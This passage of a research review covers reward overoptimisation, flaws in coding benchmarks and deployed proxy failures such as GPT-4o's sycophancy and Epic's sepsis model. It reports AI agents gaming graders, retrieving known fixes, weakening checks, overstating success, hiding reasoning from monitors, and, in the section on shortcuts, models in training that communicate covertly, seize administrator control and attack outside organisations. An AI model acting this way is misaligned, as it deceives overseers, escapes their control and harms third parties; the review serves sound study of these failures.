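In both rows, the average proxy reward rises by 15, although almost all the answers stay the same and the true reward barely changes. As the errors become larger and rarer, the KL divergence needed for this rise approaches zero. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

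This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee that an agent can safely improve on the base policy by staying close to it. Their guarantee measures closeness with the χ² divergence, which, as the last column shows, becomes enormous for these policies even though the KL divergence remains very small.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They scored random text with two reward models, and chatbot answers with one of them, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model, but using their best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

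A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a capped reward can still be wrong, as with the cleaning robot, whose sensor never counts above 24.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as a language model optimises a learned reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold-standard model. They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

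Their curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gains in gold-standard score are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it fades. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

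With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$. The standard formula for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, can convert these distances into numbers of answers.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
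| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers. Selection is also slow to do harm, because each further step in $d$ needs many times more answers. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, since it can keep changing the model itself.

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem assumes that a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they say that independence seems not to hold in practice, which may explain why gold-standard scores still fall in these curves. For example, if a proxy overrates long answers and padding makes answers worse, selecting for the error also favours worse answers. Wang and colleagues list wordiness as a form of reward hacking in current language models.

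Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well. Because a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, the rise and fall is better established than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

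Later work has also filled in how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers are available, the KL divergence is at most $K$, and a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, they prove that

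$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. No method can do better than choose the best of those, and the highest of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. Moving more than about $\log(pM)$ from the original model therefore brings no extra benefit.

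They tested this with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain for each proxy closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. Multiplying the data by 500 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%, so the peak rises slowly as preference data is added. The theorem gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict the fall after the peak, and the gold standard in these tests was again a model, not people.

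### Sudden failures in more capable agents

A proxy that worked for one agent may fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four environments and trained agents of different capacities on them. Some proxies included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, for example, by giving too little weight to smooth driving compared with short journeys. Others replaced a goal with a different measure of it, or measured it in only part of the environment.

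The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In four, the agents suddenly switched to qualitatively different behaviour as their capacity increased. The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The sudden changes are more worrying for anyone who tests a reward on a small agent first. A cleaning robot that has not discovered rugs can only raise its score by picking up dirt, so testing it at that stage would not show what it will do when it discovers them.

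### Two curves that part

Overoptimisation becomes visible only when someone measures the real outcome separately and plots it beside the proxy reward. According to Wahi, the sign of it is that the proxy reward rises between two points in training while the independent measure falls. He suggests subtracting the gap between the two measures that the original policy already had, so that an error present from the start does not look like an effect of training.

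Wahi reports research on choosing among a model's answers that found four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. The cleaning robot's true reward stayed near zero throughout training, so there was no peak at which to stop. The robot was hacking its reward but not overoptimising it, which would mean that further training had made a previously useful robot worse.

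A small decline is also hard to detect. In the best-of-$n$ example, choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 148 lowers the gain from 1.00 to 0.95. If the quality of individual answers has a standard deviation of 1, reviewers would have to score about 3,200 answers at each setting for that difference to be twice its standard error. For the drop from 1.00 to 0.38 when choosing from a million answers, they would have to score only about 20 at each setting.

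The independent measure also has to stay out of training. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward for their language model, but did not train on it because they found that an agent could hack it too with enough optimisation. Choosing the version of an agent with the best independent score also optimises that score, so the optimizer's curse applies here too.

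## How much of a language-model agent's test score reflects useful work?

A language-model agent's test score is usually the share of tasks on which its work passes an automatic check. In the most direct comparison with human judgement, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that had passed, even after a correction for their inconsistency. The models in that comparison are now more than a year old. Newer agents score much higher, but some often pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Scores can also be too low, because some tests reject correct work.

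### How graders mark an agent's work

Many coding benchmarks follow SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported to an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the change broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

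Other graders check the final state of files or records. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a sales task in which the agent tries to reach a quota and a tool adds up the sales it has recorded. The agent can also reach the quota by recording invalid sales.

A third kind of grader uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The FrontierCode benchmark combines tests with rubrics written by the maintainers of each project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). An AI model judges criteria such as readability.

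The same kinds of grader often supply the reward in training, because a check that is practical to run on a whole benchmark is usually practical to run after every training attempt. Training can then teach an agent to exploit weaknesses that the benchmark shares. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training at the company that improved by 20% over one weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. It reached about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed the same jump, and staff traced the improvement to a reward hack.

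To compare a score with useful work, write $p$ for the share of tasks that the agent passes. Let $a$ be the share of its passing work that an expert would accept, and $b$ the share of its failing work that an expert would accept. The useful share is $pa + (1-p)b$, so the reward gap is

$$p(1-a) - (1-p)b$$

Suppose an agent passes 60 out of 100 tasks, and an expert would accept its work on 42 of those 60 and on 18 of the 40 it failed. The test score and the share of useful work are both 60%, although the grader was wrong about 36 tasks.

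A grader that checks too little lowers $a$, and so does reward hacking when it produces work that an expert would reject. Tests that reject good work raise $b$. Leaked answers may not affect the gap, because an expert would accept a fix that the agent copied from the original programmer. But the agent may be unable to fix a new problem for which no answer exists.

### What maintainers would merge

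In March 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written code that had passed the benchmark tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for faults. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 tasks, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

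Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate averaged 34.9 points below it. Together, these figures imply that the agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged their work on a little over 20%.

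The correction relies on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 human-written changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. Inconsistent reviewing is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap, but the gap's size is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

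Some rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style alone does not explain the result, since METR found a similar gap when it counted every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to ready to merge.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their code, whereas a human programmer usually receives comments and tries again. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems, so it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The review was also artificial because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

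METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This is reassuring, but with so few tasks, the true share of tasks where this happens could be as high as 19%.

The study gives little evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

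### Newer models and real projects

No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's study with the models of late 2026. FrontierCode comes closest, although its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. When Lu and colleagues introduced the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Mergeable changes can lose marks for minor faults, so the share of changes that were mergeable was at least as high as these scores.

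One example shows what tests can miss. The task was to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly for now, but if someone later changes where the function prints, these warnings will be split between two places. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge the code.

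Newer models score higher. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest 100 tasks in October 2026. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier 34.3% because it comes from a revised version of the benchmark. In that version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, any run flagged for unfair internet use scores zero.

Most agent-written changes in real projects are merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports merge rates of 81.2% for changes handled by one person and 80.3% for those handled by several. These rates do not contradict METR's result, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can have its work revised before they merge it. Also, when one person runs the agent and approves its work, no independent reviewer checks it.

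### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found many errors in the other direction. The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of these tasks (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test required a function with a specific name that was not in the instructions, so a working solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions.

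These results are compatible with METR's finding that maintainers would accept few of the failed changes, partly because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model often failed. A change that fails an unfair test can also still be wrong or too badly written to merge.

Faulty tasks can help reveal whether test material has leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the instructions, for at least some tasks, so they had probably seen this material in training.

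OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI investigators working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. The engineers considered tests that checked too little to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Such faults are easy to overlook because a wrong solution that passes does not produce an error message.

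*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger repair that fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Fixed | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Too low |
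| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Most of these defects could make correct work fail. But many of the fixes were small changes to the grading files, so the total of 480 does not mean that 66% of the original marks were wrong.

Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which is strong evidence that flaws in the benchmark caused some of the earlier failures. For example, one task's instructions left out how to shorten an application's name, and no agent in the audit had solved it. After the team added that detail, all five systems it tested solved the task. But a solution that passes the tests isn't necessarily one that maintainers would merge. The fixes also predate the models, so some models may have seen them in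 training.

### How often agents exploit the grader

Researchers have measured reward hacking in very different settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents data-processing and programming tasks that had both an honest solution and a possible shortcut. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, used an AI auditor to review attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain published the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026).

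| Study | What it tested | Rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models, each on 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Gabor and colleagues | 3 coding agents on 145 clear problems | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Gabor and colleagues | The same agents on 9 problems with ambiguous or wrong tests | 22% to 44% |
| Jain | 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of successful runs retrieved the known fix |

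These rates count different behaviour, so they are not directly comparable. Thaman's agents had no internet access, whereas most of the retrieval that Jain reports relied on it. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. Two Claude models never exploited Thaman's tasks, but the results are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%. The 44% in the third row is four problems out of nine.

An agent may retrieve the answer to a task it could have solved by itself. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks in Cursor's ordinary set-up, and it retrieved the fix on about 400 of those it passed. When Cursor blocked the main routes to the answers, the score fell to 73.0%, a loss of about 100 tasks. The agent could therefore probably have solved about three-quarters of the 400 by itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied published solutions on 351 tasks.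 It still passed 237 of them when they blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, but its own model's score fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain also notes that agents tried more exploits when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping.

Exploitation can make a measurement unusable if it is common enough. METR (2026) tried to estimate a *time horizon* for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs that involved cheating.

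| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures probably understates what the model can do, since Cursor's results suggest that agents often take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

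Reward hacking also occurs outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models in eight settings, five of which did not involve code, and every model exploited the scoring in most of them. In one of them, a sales task, an agent that meets its quota with invalid sales gets a good score and leaves the company with false accounts.

### Do more capable models do this more often?

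According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. In Cursor's tests, blocking access to the answers lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than 1 point, but lowered the newer Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points. OpenAI's models did not show the same rise. Rogero reports that more capable models also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks with no honest way to pass, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models did less reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in reward hacking by release date, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

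The kind of training seems to have a more consistent effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. Thaman found rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but relied on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

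Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the conflict. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took the shortcuts more often. The rates for the two Claude models rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. More tasks are easy for a more capable model, so it needs shortcuts less often, but it can also find shortcuts that a weaker model would miss. Its measured rate of cheating on a fixed benchmark may therefore fall even if it still cheats on harder work. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

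A low rate of cheating on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from access to the answers. But Rogero reports that METR saw the same model try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode.

### Repairing a benchmark

Hidden tests are the usual defence against an agent that fits its work to the tests it can see. They help, but Gabor and colleagues found that they misclassify some solutions. On the 145 clear problems, three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test with a shortcut that does not work in general, while two of its honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. An AI judge that read the final code was better than the hidden tests at detecting clear cases of reward hacking.

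Reviewers can also read the transcript, the record of what the agent did. Cursor's auditor used transcripts to find copied fixes that were correct and would have passed any test. Reading only the agent's stated reasoning is less reliable. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning, so this check could miss the other 28%. Rogero adds that if developers use the results of such monitoring to train the model, it can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

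The grader needs an audit before it scores any agent. *BenchJack*, the auditing method in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), looks for ways to score without doing the task. The paper shows that SWE-bench's grader relied on results from an environment that the agent's own code could alter, so an agent could pass almost every task without solving it. This does not show how often agents did so. Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's code change to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. They also block internet access during the task, except for the connection to the model.

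Such measures can remove most known exploits with little effect on how many tasks agents solve. In Thaman's tests, stricter checks and tighter limits on which files agents could read cut the average rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. New models may find exploits that these measures do not cover, so the audit has to be repeated.

AI auditors reduce the work of finding faulty tasks, but people still have to check their findings. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours to check them. The engineers rejected the reported fault in 45 of the 200 tasks the audits had flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution tried to solve it from the new text. The team kept the new text only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden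 tests.

Even with these repairs, experts have to review a random sample of the work to find out whether passing work is good enough to use. Suppose an agent passes 900 tasks out of 1,000, and a reviewer accepts 60 of 100 randomly chosen passes and 2 of 25 randomly chosen failures. The estimated share of useful work is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 55%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Almost all of that margin comes from the passes, because they make up 90% of the work. As test scores rise, reviewers therefore learn more from checking additional passes than from investigating the few remaining failures. They should also review some human-written work without being told whether a person or the agent produced it, as METR's maintainers did, to find out how often they reject work that is good enough.

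## What has happened when systems with a wrong reward or a wrong model were deployed?

Several well-known failures involved systems that had looked good in their developers' own tests. Two of OpenAI's chatbot updates and Twitter's ranking of posts show what a wrong reward can do. A hospital sepsis alarm and Zillow's house-buying programme show the effects of a wrong model. The alarm and Zillow's price forecasts are predictors, not agents trained by reward, but their errors still do damage because people use the predictions to decide whether to treat a patient or buy a house.

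### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

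OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

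A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though both rewards are calculated as before.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' response.

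The A/B test took place in the real environment, but it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so it shared the reward's weakness. An independent measure might have been whether people still thought the advice was good a month later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

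OpenAI noticed the problem from early use and feedback over the weekend after the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and restored the old version over the next day or so. The fault was in the reward, but it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The company has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good, and that it may offer some models to volunteers first, a form of staged release.

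### Goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select.

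Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with the words higher. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

However, a third of the goblin mentions appeared in conversations with people who had not selected the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers written under those instructions earned the reward. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as examples for further training, which probably taught later models the same habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

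No test score fell, because a single mention of a goblin doesn't make an answer worse, so people found the pattern only by reading the answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed at once that it often mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

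The damage was trivial, but few reward flaws are as well documented. A reward for one optional feature changed models without it. Removing the reward was not enough to stop the behaviour, because the behaviour had already entered the training data.

### Shortcuts outside the test

Reward hacking by coding agents also occurs in ordinary work. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions were flagrant or highly consequential cases. Such records do not show which reward taught the agents this behaviour.

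A more serious case shows that an agent can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to release it. Rogero writes that OpenAI models still in training exploited an internal software-management system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

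### Clicks and stated preferences

A social network can fully meet its proxy goal and still serve its users poorly. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The company's own trials had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with a newest-first feed.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed 806 users two sets of posts, mixed together in random order, and asked about each post whether they wanted to see others like it. One set was the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for that person, which a browser extension collected. The other was the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed.

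| Difference between the algorithm's choices and the newest posts | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Users want to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

The average over all posts hides the loss on political ones. A company that tracked only that average would see a small improvement.

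Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's posts by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy if the aim is better public debate. They may still be a better proxy than engagement, although this test could only reorder about twenty posts per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

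The study recorded each feed only once, so it cannot show lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation. The study's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a newer, longer experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one that showed the newest posts first, and one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed the participants every week. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform, so changing the reward need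 not drive users away.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, sells a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

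Researchers usually measure such a model by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught just 183 of the cases that clinicians had not treated in time, which are the ones where an alert could help most.

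The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference from Epic's figures. The developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor was already worried.

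A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital tested this by changing which predictions it counted. The middle three rows below show the results, from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

| Version and place | Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | By Epic's definition of sepsis | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, Michigan | Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
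| Version 1, Michigan | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Version 1, Michigan | Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Version 2, four health systems | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 2, four health systems | Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80–0.90 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the 2021 study had not taken account of the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said that the alert threshold was low and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases. Changing the threshold would not affect the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated by comparing patients' scores directly.

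The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals. The first version of the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in these patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital tunes on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits and is the source of the last two rows of the table. The new version outperformed the old one at every site and lost little accuracy when limited to predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients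 it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold copied from another hospital could perform very differently. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

An alarm already in use can also distort the data used to evaluate it. This study counts patients as having sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics for them. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a false alarm may be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the second version, which suggests that the effect was small, but they had already been using alerts from the first.

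Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 visits, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition the model was trained on, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the second version's accuracy may therefore still come from clinicians' suspicions.

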